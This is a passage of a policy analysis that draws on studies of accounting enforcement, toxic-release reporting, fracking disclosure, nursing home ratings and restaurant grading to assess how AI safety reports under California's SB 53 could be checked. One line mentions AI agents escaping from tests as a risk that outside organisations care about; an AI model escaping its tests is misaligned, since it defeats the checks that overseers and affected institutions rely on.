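Two other results made Daske and colleagues doubt that the new rules caused most of the improvement. Companies that had already adopted IFRS voluntarily saw their liquidity improve again when it became compulsory, and by more than companies switching for the first time. Tests found no statistical support for one possible explanation, that investors could now compare these companies with others using the same rules. The researchers also tracked liquidity month by month as more companies in each country published their first IFRS accounts. This method better separates the effect of the new accounts from other changes, and it produced considerably smaller gains.

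Many later studies also reported benefits around the switch, but more studies add little if they all attribute the effects of other changes in the same year to IFRS. Leuz (2015), who had worked on the 2008 study, made this point in a presentation, arguing that "piling up" research does not really work.

### Separating the rules from the checks

To find out what else had changed, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) surveyed national regulators and accounting specialists at the audit firm PwC for *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. They asked whether and when, between 2001 and 2009, each country had substantially changed how it enforced accounting rules. They looked mainly for a move to proactive reviews, in which officials, like those at the SEC in the United States, choose which accounts to examine instead of waiting for complaints.

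Five European countries made such a change as they adopted IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Norway is not in the EU but follows its securities rules. Finland had done nothing to enforce accounting standards before January 2005. The United Kingdom's review panel used to act only on complaints and similar prompts, but by April 2005 it was selecting accounts at random and by risk, and it later examined 200 to 300 reports a year. Germany's new panel reviewed about 130 companies in each of its first two years and found errors at roughly a third of them.

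Christensen and colleagues compared these five countries with the rest of the EU, countries elsewhere that adopted IFRS, and countries that did not. Their data cover 56 countries from 2001 to 2009.

The main estimate of the effects allows liquidity to follow a different trend in each of three groups: the EU, other IFRS countries and countries without IFRS. A stricter estimate uses only differences between companies in the same country and quarter, which removes the effect of any national event that affects them all equally. This is possible because companies' financial years end on different dates. A company whose year ended in December 2005 published its first IFRS accounts in early 2006, while one whose year ended the following June did so about six months later. In between, only the first company was reporting under IFRS.

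| Countries that adopted IFRS | Change in spread, main comparison | Change in spread, within-country comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Five that changed enforcement at the same time | 35% narrower | 17% narrower |
| Rest of the EU | 1% narrower (could be chance) | 7% narrower (could be chance) |
| Outside the EU | 9% wider (could be chance) | 6% wider (could be chance) |

The median spread in the study was 1% of the share price, and a 35% reduction would lower it to 0.65%. Across all the IFRS countries, spreads hardly changed.

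The size of the gain in the five countries is uncertain, since the stricter method halves it. Under that method, a gap this large between the five and the rest of the EU would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence is firmer for a measure that combines the spread with three other signs of liquidity. On that measure, liquidity improved by 18% to 23% in the five countries, and the difference from the rest of the EU is significant under both methods.

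### Ruling out other explanations

The EU also introduced laws on insider trading, takeovers and other market matters in these years. When Christensen and colleagues accounted for five of these laws, the estimated gain in the EU barely changed.

Countries with equally strong institutions but no change in enforcement mostly saw no reliable gain. This suggests that the five countries did not gain simply because they had better institutions and so applied the new rules more faithfully. Australia's enforcement, for example, had long resembled the United Kingdom's, and it adopted IFRS in the same year, yet its companies' shares did not become significantly easier to trade. However, under the stricter method, the combined measure improved by about 11% in well-regulated EU countries that had not substantially changed enforcement. Denmark, which tightened its enforcement more gradually, accounts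 for part of this improvement.

Companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily offer a more direct test, because in 2005 their accounting rules hardly changed but the checks on their reporting did. In the five countries, their spreads narrowed by about a quarter, statistically indistinguishable from the change among first-time adopters. Voluntary adopters in the rest of the EU saw no reliable change. If voluntary adopters had benefited mainly because other companies switched to the same rules, spreads should have narrowed there too.

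Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey adopted IFRS two or three years before they strengthened enforcement. Across the countries that staggered the changes this way, the combined measure improved by about 16% after the change in enforcement, with no detectable gain from IFRS itself. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and liquidity there improved by about 15%. But Japan was responding to corporate scandals, and it also tightened its audit rules and extended penalties, so its gain doesn't show what reviews of accounts achieve by themselves.

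### Whether rules and checks need each other

The main objection is that the effects of the reporting rules and their enforcement may not be separable. *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (Barth and Israeli, 2013), a published response, argues that the same evidence shows benefits from both, and that the benefits were largest where countries combined them. It concludes that both are necessary.

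Some of the numbers support them. The combined measure improved by about 24% where IFRS and stronger enforcement arrived together, compared with 16% where enforcement changed separately. That difference could be due to chance. But Christensen and colleagues also used a simpler model to test directly for an extra gain from making both changes together, and they found a significant one for spreads, though not for the combined measure.

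Liquidity in Japan improved without IFRS, which appears to contradict Barth and Israeli. But Japanese companies already followed national accounting standards, so officials had rules to check the accounts against. The Japanese result therefore shows only that enforcement can help without IFRS. No country in the study strengthened enforcement while letting companies invent their own accounting methods, so the study doesn't show whether enforcement can help without any standards.

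The study shows that replacing one established common measure with another had little effect on liquidity. It is much weaker evidence about introducing a common measure where none exists, as would be the case for AI. Christensen and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they accept that IFRS, or high-quality standards more generally, may have played some part.

### Did accounts become more comparable?

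Liquidity is an indirect way to judge comparability. Suppose an investor can now see that a Spanish retailer is more profitable than a French one, because both calculate profit the same way. The investor makes a better choice, but neither company's spread has to narrow.

Christensen and colleagues summarise other studies, which found that foreign investors put more money into the shares and bonds of companies in countries that adopted IFRS, and that American investors became less inclined to favour their home market. Foreign accounts becoming easier to compare could explain both changes, but so could stricter enforcement, by making the accounts easier to trust.

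Analysts' forecasts of company profits provide better evidence. They became more accurate after the switch, but only in countries that had strong legal systems and whose old rules had differed a lot from IFRS. Daske and colleagues (2008) likewise found the largest market gains where both conditions held. The new rules seem to have helped when they changed what companies reported and were enforced.

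Christensen and colleagues found the opposite pattern among their five countries, where liquidity generally improved more if the old rules had been close to IFRS. Five countries are too few to settle the question. Comparability probably improved in some places, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence on enforcement.

### Adopting the standard in name only

Companies have to use judgement even when a standard prescribes the method. For example, a company that buys a machine for €10 million has to estimate how long the machine will last. If it spreads the cost evenly over five years, it records €2 million a year, but if it estimates ten years, it records €1 million a year and reports a higher profit. The company would be following the standard either way, provided that its estimate was honest.

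Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, therefore asked which companies had changed their reporting in substance. They looked for changes around the time of each switch in the company's incentives to report openly, its actual reporting, and its external reporting environment. Incentives depend on features such as a company's size, its debts, its foreign sales and how much of its stock insiders hold. They classified companies that showed real change as "serious" adopters and those that took on IFRS mainly in name as "label" adopters.

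Among companies that switched voluntarily, liquidity and the cost of capital (the return investors demand for their money) often did not change on average. But serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw neither benefit. Daske and colleagues found similar results when IFRS was compulsory.

This result shows that investors could not rely on the name of the standard to tell how informative a company's accounts were. It doesn't prove that serious adoption of IFRS caused the gains. A company preparing to raise money abroad might adopt IFRS as part of a wider effort to become more open, in which case its investors would be responding to the wider effort.

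An agreed AI safety test would leave similar room for judgement in whatever it did not specify. Two developers could run the same tasks on the same harness and truthfully report that they had followed the standard, even if one spent a month finding instructions that brought out its model's best performance and the other spent an afternoon.

### What this implies for AI safety reports

California's law has neither a common test nor routine official checks. The European evidence suggests that adding a common test without checking how developers apply it would achieve less than its supporters hope.

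Inspectors would still need standards to work from. Germany's panel could identify an error because accounting rules set out how a company should treat each item. An inspector at an AI company could check which tests the company had run, but without a standard could not judge whether they were suitable or make the scores comparable with a rival's.

Accounting was also mature by 2005. National standards had developed over a long time, and companies and officials broadly agreed on what revenue and profit were. AI tests are still changing, so inspectors would find it harder to decide what counts as an error.

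Companies in the study also had commercial reasons to want investors to trust their accounts. Lower spreads saved the investors in an average company in the five countries roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a year in trading costs, and investors who trust a company's accounts may supply money more cheaply. Most of the people exposed to a catastrophic AI accident can't offer AI companies a similar reward, so checking may have to rely more on penalties than it did in Europe.

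AI companies' disclosures should be easier to review in one respect, because there are few large frontier developers. Dutch officials at first reviewed only about 10% of listed companies a year, and the German panel about 15%. Iceland had fewer than ten listed companies, and its regulator assigned two people to review them. The study had too little data to measure the effect on Icelandic investors, but Iceland's example shows that reviewing a small industry doesn't require a large staff. California could examine every large frontier developer each year.

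## Public reporting of toxic chemical releases

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required factories in the United States to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. It created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of these reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Officials who enforce accounting standards can check a company's figures against detailed rules, but factories could estimate their own releases, so officials had much less basis for checking the figures. Like California's AI law, the Act deals mainly with harm to people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders.

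### A standard form without a standard method

The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011) requires plants to report their releases of listed chemicals. It originally covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. After a two-year phase-in, a plant had to report on any listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. For each chemical, the plant states how much entered the air, water and land and how it treated its waste. A senior official signs to certify that the report is accurate and complete. The first forms, for releases in 1987, were due in July 1988, and the EPA published the data in June 1989.

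Anyone may petition the EPA to add a chemical to the list, and the agency has 180 days to respond. If a state governor petitions, the chemical is added automatically unless the EPA acts in time. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026) reports that the inventory now covers 206 PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals that persist in the environment and the human body.

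Because the list of chemicals is fixed, a plant can't report only the ones it handles well, while AI developers can still be selective in what they report. Common units also let readers compare plants. For 2003, anyone could see that two Chevron refineries, one in California and one in Mississippi, had each reported releasing about a million pounds of toxic chemicals.

But the inventory does not fully standardize how plants measure their releases. A plant may use monitoring data it already collects under other rules or, if it has none, "reasonable estimates". The law requires no new measurements. Suppose two identical plants each have 500 valves that leak slightly. One multiplies 500 by an industry average of 10 pounds per valve per year and reports 5,000 pounds. The other tests a few of its valves, finds an average of 4 pounds and reports 2,000. Both estimates may be reasonable, but a reader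 would wrongly conclude that the second plant is cleaner.

Congress considered a way to check such figures, and ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of it. The method, called "mass balance", compares the amount of a chemical that enters a plant with the amounts that leave it, stay there or get used up. If a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, sells 90,000 pounds in its products and destroys 4,000, the other 6,000 pounds are unaccounted for. If the plant reported releasing 2,000 pounds, an inspector could ask about the remaining 4,000. The method is less precise than it looks, because a 1% error in the amount bought changes the 6,000-pound figure by 1,000 pounds. The standard form doesn't require a mass balance.

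### Share prices and later cuts

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the data were first published, journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and the shares of companies in the inventory fell relative to the market. The law set no limit on releases, so investors may have been expecting lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that companies whose share prices fell most on the day the toxic release data were published later reduced their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

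Investor pressure may explain this, which would mean disclosure worked as intended, but there are two other possible explanations. Companies with unusually high emissions in one year tend to have more typical emissions later, whatever investors do. Companies also calculated their own emissions, so those under the most pressure had the most reason to look for a method that gave lower figures.

Total reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1995. Many people credit disclosure for this, and Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tests that belief at oil refineries. It is hard to test because nobody kept comparable records before the law. Emissions may already have been falling, and other pollution rules may have reduced them further. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) cites the missing earlier data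 as one reason researchers still dispute the inventory's effects.

It is also unclear how much the neighbours of polluting plants used the data. House prices hardly changed when reported releases fell, and even after a large reported drop, economists could rule out a price increase of more than 0.5%. But Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when more data appeared in the inventory. Both findings could be right if people notice new information about a plant but don't follow its figures from year to year.

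### Reductions on paper

A plant can report a large reduction in toxic releases even if its actual releases fall only slightly. For *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998), the Hampshire Research Institute surveyed plants by telephone to find out what explained their reported reductions, including how much came from changes in operations and production levels.

Reporting thresholds can make a plant's public figure fall much more than its actual releases. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 1,000. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases about 920. It is now below the reporting threshold, so its public figure drops from 1,000 pounds to nothing. A plant that uses 18,000 pounds of one cleaning solvent could also replace half of it with another listed solvent. It would then use 9,000 pounds of each and have to report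 neither.

Changes in method can also lower reported releases without lowering actual releases. If the first plant in the valve example adopted the second plant's method, its reported releases would fall by 60% while the valves leaked as much as before, although the new figure might well be more accurate.

Some real reductions also have little to do with cleaner production. A factory that makes fewer goods usually releases less. EPA's *Trends in Releases* shows that total releases fell 21% from 2013 to 2022, and the largest part of that fall came from metal mines disposing of less waste on land. Readers can learn little from that total about the air near a chemical plant.

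EPA figures show that toxic chemical releases fell 54% between 1998 and 2023, although *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) reports that they rose by about 10% from 2021 to 2023, to 3.35 billion pounds. Changes in how releases are counted probably can't explain all of such a long decline, but the totals don't show how much of it is due to them.

### Testing the reports against air monitors and digits

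Outsiders can check reported emissions against measurements of the air, but they have no similar check on most AI safety results. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, measured concentrations did not always fall as much as expected. A mismatch doesn't prove that a plant misreported, since monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, but it gives inspectors a reason to investigate.

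They also tested the digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that range from small to very large, far more begin with 1 than with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth shows why. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year, its first digit is 1 for a little over seven years, until it reaches 200. Its first digit is 9 for only about one year, as it grows from 900 to 1,000. The first digit is therefore 1 for about 30% of the time it takes to grow from 100 to 1,000, and 9 for less than 5%.

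People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. If 1,000 plants report their emissions of a chemical, about 79 of the figures should begin with 5. If 150 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and some plants may have reported round guesses such as 500 or 5,000 pounds. Some real data don't follow Benford's law, so de Marchi and Hamilton used the concentrations measured by the monitors as a guide. If low first digits were the most common in a chemical's measured concentrations, they expected the same in the plants' reports.

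The test can detect invented or heavily rounded figures but not consistent underreporting. If every plant reported exactly half its true emissions, the digits would still follow Benford's law, because scaling every number by the same factor preserves the pattern. Only a comparison with outside measurements would reveal the underreporting. The test also can't show which report is wrong or whether anyone meant to deceive.

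Later digit tests were more favourable to the inventory. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used a regulatory change as an experiment and concluded that lead reports had become more accurate. A test of all the inventory's release and disposal figures found no sign of widespread error or manipulation, though it would not have detected consistent underreporting.

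Non-reporting seems to have had a limited effect on the totals. Officials in Minnesota searched for plants that had failed to file and found many, but most were smaller polluters.

Individual figures can still be badly wrong. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found data on the EPA's website that seemed to show dangerous emissions and flagrant misconduct, but its reporters investigated and found that the figures were false. The figures could have worried a plant's neighbours for no reason. Nobody had protested and no agency had acted, which suggests that few people were reading the data closely.

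Errors can also make pollution look lower than it is. Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental campaign group's news site, reports a study in which refineries underreported benzene by as much as 28-fold. The researchers compared measured concentrations with those they would expect from the refineries' reported emissions. The study shows how far a company's estimates can be from what instruments measure, but not how accurate the Toxics Release Inventory is, because the emissions reports came from a different EPA database, the National Emissions Inventory.

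### Disclosure of fracking chemicals

Better evidence that imperfect disclosure can reduce pollution comes from hydraulic fracturing (fracking), in which companies pump fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas. Federal law largely exempts fracking from its rules on injecting chemicals underground, so companies did not have to disclose what was in the fluid. Between 2010 and 2015, many states began requiring companies to report on each new well.

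The form gives the operator's name, the well's exact location, the dates of the work and the volume of water used. It also lists the fluid's ingredients and their concentrations. A company can withhold the identity of an ingredient as a trade secret, but it still has to report the amount.

Most states had companies file these forms with FracFocus, an online registry that began as a voluntary project in April 2011. Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen (2013), in *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, found that eleven states directed or allowed companies to use it two years later, and argued that it was not fit for checking compliance with the law. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, Konschnik et al. criticised the registry for hiding the identity of chemicals and listing some that did not exist. Konschnik also explained in a talk, summarised in Harvard Kennedy School's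 *The Role of Chemicals Reporting in Controlling Hydraulic Fracturing Risks*, that the early voluntary reports contained frequent errors in chemical names and well locations.

Making disclosure mandatory did not solve the trade-secret problem. Researchers who later reviewed more than 96,000 forms expected the mandatory ones to be more complete, but companies seemed to have disclosed more when the system was voluntary. The policy looked like a failure if judged only by the quality of the forms.

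### Whether the water became cleaner

Bonetti and colleagues judged it by water quality instead. Fracking wells bring up very salty water from deep underground, and spills and leaks can carry it into rivers. The researchers tracked bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are common in this wastewater, using 325,351 measurements from 16 states between 2006 and 2019. The measurements came from public monitoring programmes and similar outside sources, so companies could not improve the results by changing how they filled in a form.

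The study compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's mandate. Suppose the salt concentration falls to 80% of its old level in a river area with fracking wells and to 90% in a neighbouring area with none. Dividing 80% by 90% gives about 89%, so the estimated effect of the mandate would be a reduction of about 11%. This excludes changes, such as a wet year, that affected both areas equally. The states acted at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the results.

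Across the four substances, concentrations fell by 14% relative to other areas in the same state and by 9% relative to areas in the same smaller river basin. The change in bromide was not statistically significant. Some of the comparison areas were downstream of fracking wells and may have become cleaner too, which would hide part of the effect. Limiting the comparison to areas on higher ground raised the estimate to about 17%. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), another version of the paper, gives the range as 9% to 17%.

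Several checks support the conclusion that the mandates caused the improvement. Concentrations were not falling faster in fracking areas before the mandates. They did not change significantly in areas with only conventional wells, which the new rules did not cover, and most measures of pollution unrelated to fracking did not change significantly either. The result also held after controlling for other state rules on drilling and wastewater.

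The timing also fits. Concentrations usually spike about three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well brings up large amounts of wastewater, and this spike was 22% smaller after the mandates. Reported spills and similar incidents also became less common in the four states with suitable data.

Companies mostly achieved this by operating more carefully, and less drilling accounted for under a tenth of the improvement. Operating more carefully makes economic sense, since a well costs $4 million to $12 million and the International Energy Agency puts the extra cost of handling and treating its wastewater properly at about $1.6 million.

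These improvements are modest, but the problem was often small to begin with. An earlier study by the same researchers found that fracking raised salt concentrations in many places but left them well below toxic levels. Even small increases can harm river life, though, so the reductions probably had some ecological value.

### How public pressure reached the drillers

Fracking companies also reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals once they had to disclose them. But this did not explain the improvement in water quality, which was about as large where the fluids had become less toxic as where they had not. The salts came from deep underground, and the forms contained no information about how well a company handled its wastewater.

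Bonetti and colleagues argue that the mandates worked by drawing attention to the wells and the companies drilling them. After a mandate took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking and the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Because these increases followed the mandates, rising pressure is less likely to have caused both the laws and the cleaner water.

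Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and where coverage or volunteering grew most. It also improved more where publicly traded companies owned a larger share of the wells. Newspapers and active local groups are not randomly distributed, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but together these patterns make public pressure a convincing explanation. Learning from rivals may help explain lower emissions under carbon reporting, but here, copying other companies' fluids would not have kept salty wastewater out of rivers.

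The format of the data mattered too. FracFocus improved its website three times during the study, and salt levels fell further afterwards. In 2015, the environmental group SkyTruth, which had criticised the registry for years, welcomed the registry's decision to publish its data in machine-readable form. Water quality also improved more in states with shorter filing deadlines. Stricter rules on trade secrets seemed to help, but that difference could be due to chance.

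Public pressure rose more in counties with wealthier and better-educated households. This fits the earlier warning that disclosure suits only risks for which unequal protection is acceptable.

### What made imperfect data usable

The mandates for factories and fracking wells had features that AI safety reports mostly lack, including a physical unit of measurement. A pound of benzene is the same amount in Texas as in Ohio, even if two plants estimate it differently, and someone else can test the air for it. A score of 58% on a virology test is defined by that test and can't be measured independently of it.

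A pound of mercury can do far more harm than a pound of many other chemicals, so the amount released doesn't by itself measure the danger. To help with this, the EPA published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities used for decades to hold polluters to account. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that this year's estimates are missing. People can still look up emissions, but they have lost an official guide to how those emissions may affect their health.

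Local residents also had a personal reason to look. They could learn from a fracking form which company was drilling near them, then protest at the site or call a local reporter. Few AI risks are tied to a particular place, but hospitals, banks and software platforms that depend on secure computers might play the role that residents did, since they have a direct interest in whether AI agents escape from tests. They would need reports specific enough to act on.

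Such organisations could also supply outside measurements. According to California's Attorney General, OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, much as a factory might learn of a leak from someone downstream. But under SB 53 the state keeps incident reports confidential, so a company that detects an intrusion can't check the developer's report against its own logs.

The fracking study also depended on water measurements from before the mandates. Researchers never had comparable data from before the Toxics Release Inventory, and they still argue about what it achieved. Researchers who try to measure SB 53's effect on dangerous incidents will face the same problem unless someone can reconstruct how often such incidents happened before 2026.

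## Quality ratings of nursing homes and restaurants

Nursing homes and restaurants in the United States both receive public ratings based on detailed written definitions. Every nursing home uses the same definition of a serious fall, whereas factories could use any reasonable method to estimate their toxic releases. Nursing homes report these falls themselves, while health inspectors visit and score restaurants. The nursing home rating therefore tests whether a shared definition is enough to make self-reports accurate, and restaurant grades test what official inspection adds.

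### What nursing homes report about themselves

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. According to CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), the ratings are mainly meant to give residents and their families an easy way to tell good homes from bad ones. The technical guide, *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), covers an overall rating and separate ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures. CMS publishes the ratings on its Care Compare website.

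Inspectors produce the first of these ratings. Most of the dispute about accuracy concerns the quality measures. Slides from a webinar hosted by LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for people in long-term care, list two sources for these measures: bills and the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment of each resident that the home's own staff complete.

The assessment form leaves little room for interpretation on falls. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* explains that a fall counts as causing major injury if it leads to a broken bone, a dislocated joint, a closed head injury with altered consciousness, or a subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull). Staff enter the number of such falls as zero, one, or two or more, and CMS publishes the percentage of long-stay residents who had at least one. Pressure ulcers require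 more judgement than an injury such as a broken hip, because staff have to grade how deep the wound is.

### Checking the reports against hospital bills

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), checks whether nursing homes recorded the falls that appear in hospitals' Medicare bills. A resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital's bill gives auditors a second record of the fall, made by someone with no stake in the home's rating.

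Nursing homes failed to report nearly 18,400 of about 42,000 serious falls between July 2022 and June 2023, according to LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025). The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. For-profit homes, large homes and homes belonging to chains omitted falls most often. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* had earlier applied the same check to agencies that care for patients in their own homes and found an even larger share unreported.

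Omissions on this scale can make the ranking of homes wrong if some homes leave out a larger share of their falls than others. If every home left out 43%, all the published rates would be too low, but the safest home would still have the lowest rate. Suppose instead that two homes each have 100 long-stay residents. In the first, four residents have a serious fall and the home reports all four. In the second, six do and the home reports two. Care Compare would show 4% for the first home and 2% for the second, so a family trying to avoid falls would choose the more dangerous one.

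The HHS inspector general found this kind of distortion. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that appeared in hospital bills, and the inspector general concluded that low rates probably reflect missing reports rather than safe homes. Some link between low rates and missing reports is unavoidable, since leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate. The link doesn't prove that any home hid falls on purpose, but the published rates mislead families choosing a home whether or not the omissions were deliberate.

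The 43% figure may overstate the gap in the published measure for long-stay residents. The audit also counted falls among short-stay residents, which homes were more likely to omit. However, the hospital bills showed only falls that led to a hospital stay.

The published fall rates are unreliable, but the overall star ratings seem to carry some information about falls. When the inspector general counted falls from hospital bills, homes with fewer stars or fewer nurses had more falls, according to AGG's law firm summary, *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. The most likely reason is that part of each star rating comes from inspectors, whom the home can't overrule.

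Nursing homes have a motive to leave out falls, because reporting them can lower their scores. The motive is stronger where CMS scores homes against one another. For antipsychotic drug use, for example, CMS sorts homes into ten equal groups by performance. Under that kind of scoring, a home that under-reports moves up and pushes a more candid home down, so honest reporting hurts a home's score more as its competitors under-report more.

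### Replacing self-reports with records

CMS has started to rely less on what homes report. In January 2026, it began using billing and other insurance records, along with homes' own assessments, to measure antipsychotic drug use among long-stay residents, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing home industry's association. Since 2023, CMS has also adjusted the quality ratings of homes that wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia.

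Work on fall reporting is further behind. The inspector general recommended that CMS take steps to make the fall reports complete and accurate, and explore whether the same approach could improve its other quality measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but the inspector general still lists them as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

This kind of check is cheap because it uses bills that hospitals already send for their own reasons, instead of visits to thousands of nursing homes. AI developers have a rough equivalent in the logs and computing bills from their test runs, which an auditor could search for unpublished tests.

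### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a television station in Los Angeles broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the result of their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card with their numerical score.

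Inspectors started from 100 and took off a fixed number of points for each problem, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches, and two for a dirty toilet. A restaurant marked down for only these three problems would score 90 and receive an A. If a more thorough inspector also noticed badly washed cutlery and took off another five points, the restaurant would get a B.

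Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied what followed, using data on every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and on the revenue of thousands of restaurants. Average scores rose from around 75 in the first half of that period to about 90 in the second. Much of this rise came from changes to the county's scoring rules. A change in July 1997 alone added about eight points, and the county changed the rules again in March 1998. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie attributed an increase of 4.4 points to the compulsory cards.

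Customers responded to the hygiene grade cards. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display the card. Their scores rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under the compulsory rule. This looks like the "unraveling" that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, since a free, official card removes the cost of proving quality, but Jin and Leslie warn against that interpretation because the restaurants may have expected their cities to adopt the rule soon.

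### The fall in hospital admissions

Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. An inspector who knows that a B will hurt the owner's business may hesitate to deduct the point that would lower the grade from an A. Jin and Leslie therefore used hospital records, which do not depend on inspectors. They found that the cards reduced admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles by about 20%, and concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

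That result became influential. By 2019 nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading, and someone cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers found. *Full Disclosure* rated restaurant grading as one of only two "highly effective" disclosure policies, relying on the evidence from Los Angeles. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who consider most mandated disclosure a failure, treated it as an exception.

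Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, set out to build on Jin and Leslie's result. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, with hospital admissions as the outcome. They calculated that even a 20% effect would be very hard to detect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles case to see how Jin and Leslie had detected one. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected official reports of illness, which are far more numerous than admissions. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in 1995–99, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases.

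The longer record revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state in the years before the grade cards, and the main source appears to have been a single large egg farm. As the outbreak faded, illness fell in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties that had no new grades. Orange County, which did not grade restaurants at all, followed almost the same path:

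| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak had not affected. Their data began in 1995, so they could not see how unusual the preceding years had been. Ho and colleagues ran the same model on the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. They found a fall in admissions of about a quarter there, much the same as for Los Angeles with the same data. Because the model shows an effect even where there were no new cards, it can't show that the cards worked in Los Angeles.

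### An assumption in the model

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because cleaner restaurants should not affect them. Their model allowed food-borne illness and other digestive disorders to follow different trends in Los Angeles, but assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

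Between the years before the cards and the years after, admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both. The correct estimate of the cards' effect is therefore close to zero. But the model compared both types of admissions in Los Angeles with the average of the two trends outside it, a fall of about 5%. This made the fall in food-borne illness and the rise in other disorders in Los Angeles both seem unusually fast. The model added these two errors together and produced an apparent effect of about 24%.

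Correcting the assumption alone still leaves a fall of about 14% to 18% when Los Angeles is compared with all of California. The effect disappears when Ho and colleagues also account for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its southern neighbours or by including campylobacter, the other main cause of bacterial food poisoning, so that salmonella makes up less of the total. An earlier follow-up by Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) included campylobacter and found a fall of 13.1%, but Ho and colleagues say it made the same mistake about trends and did not account for the outbreak.

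### The reply

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene across the whole region. If so, the southern counties are a poor comparison because they benefited too.

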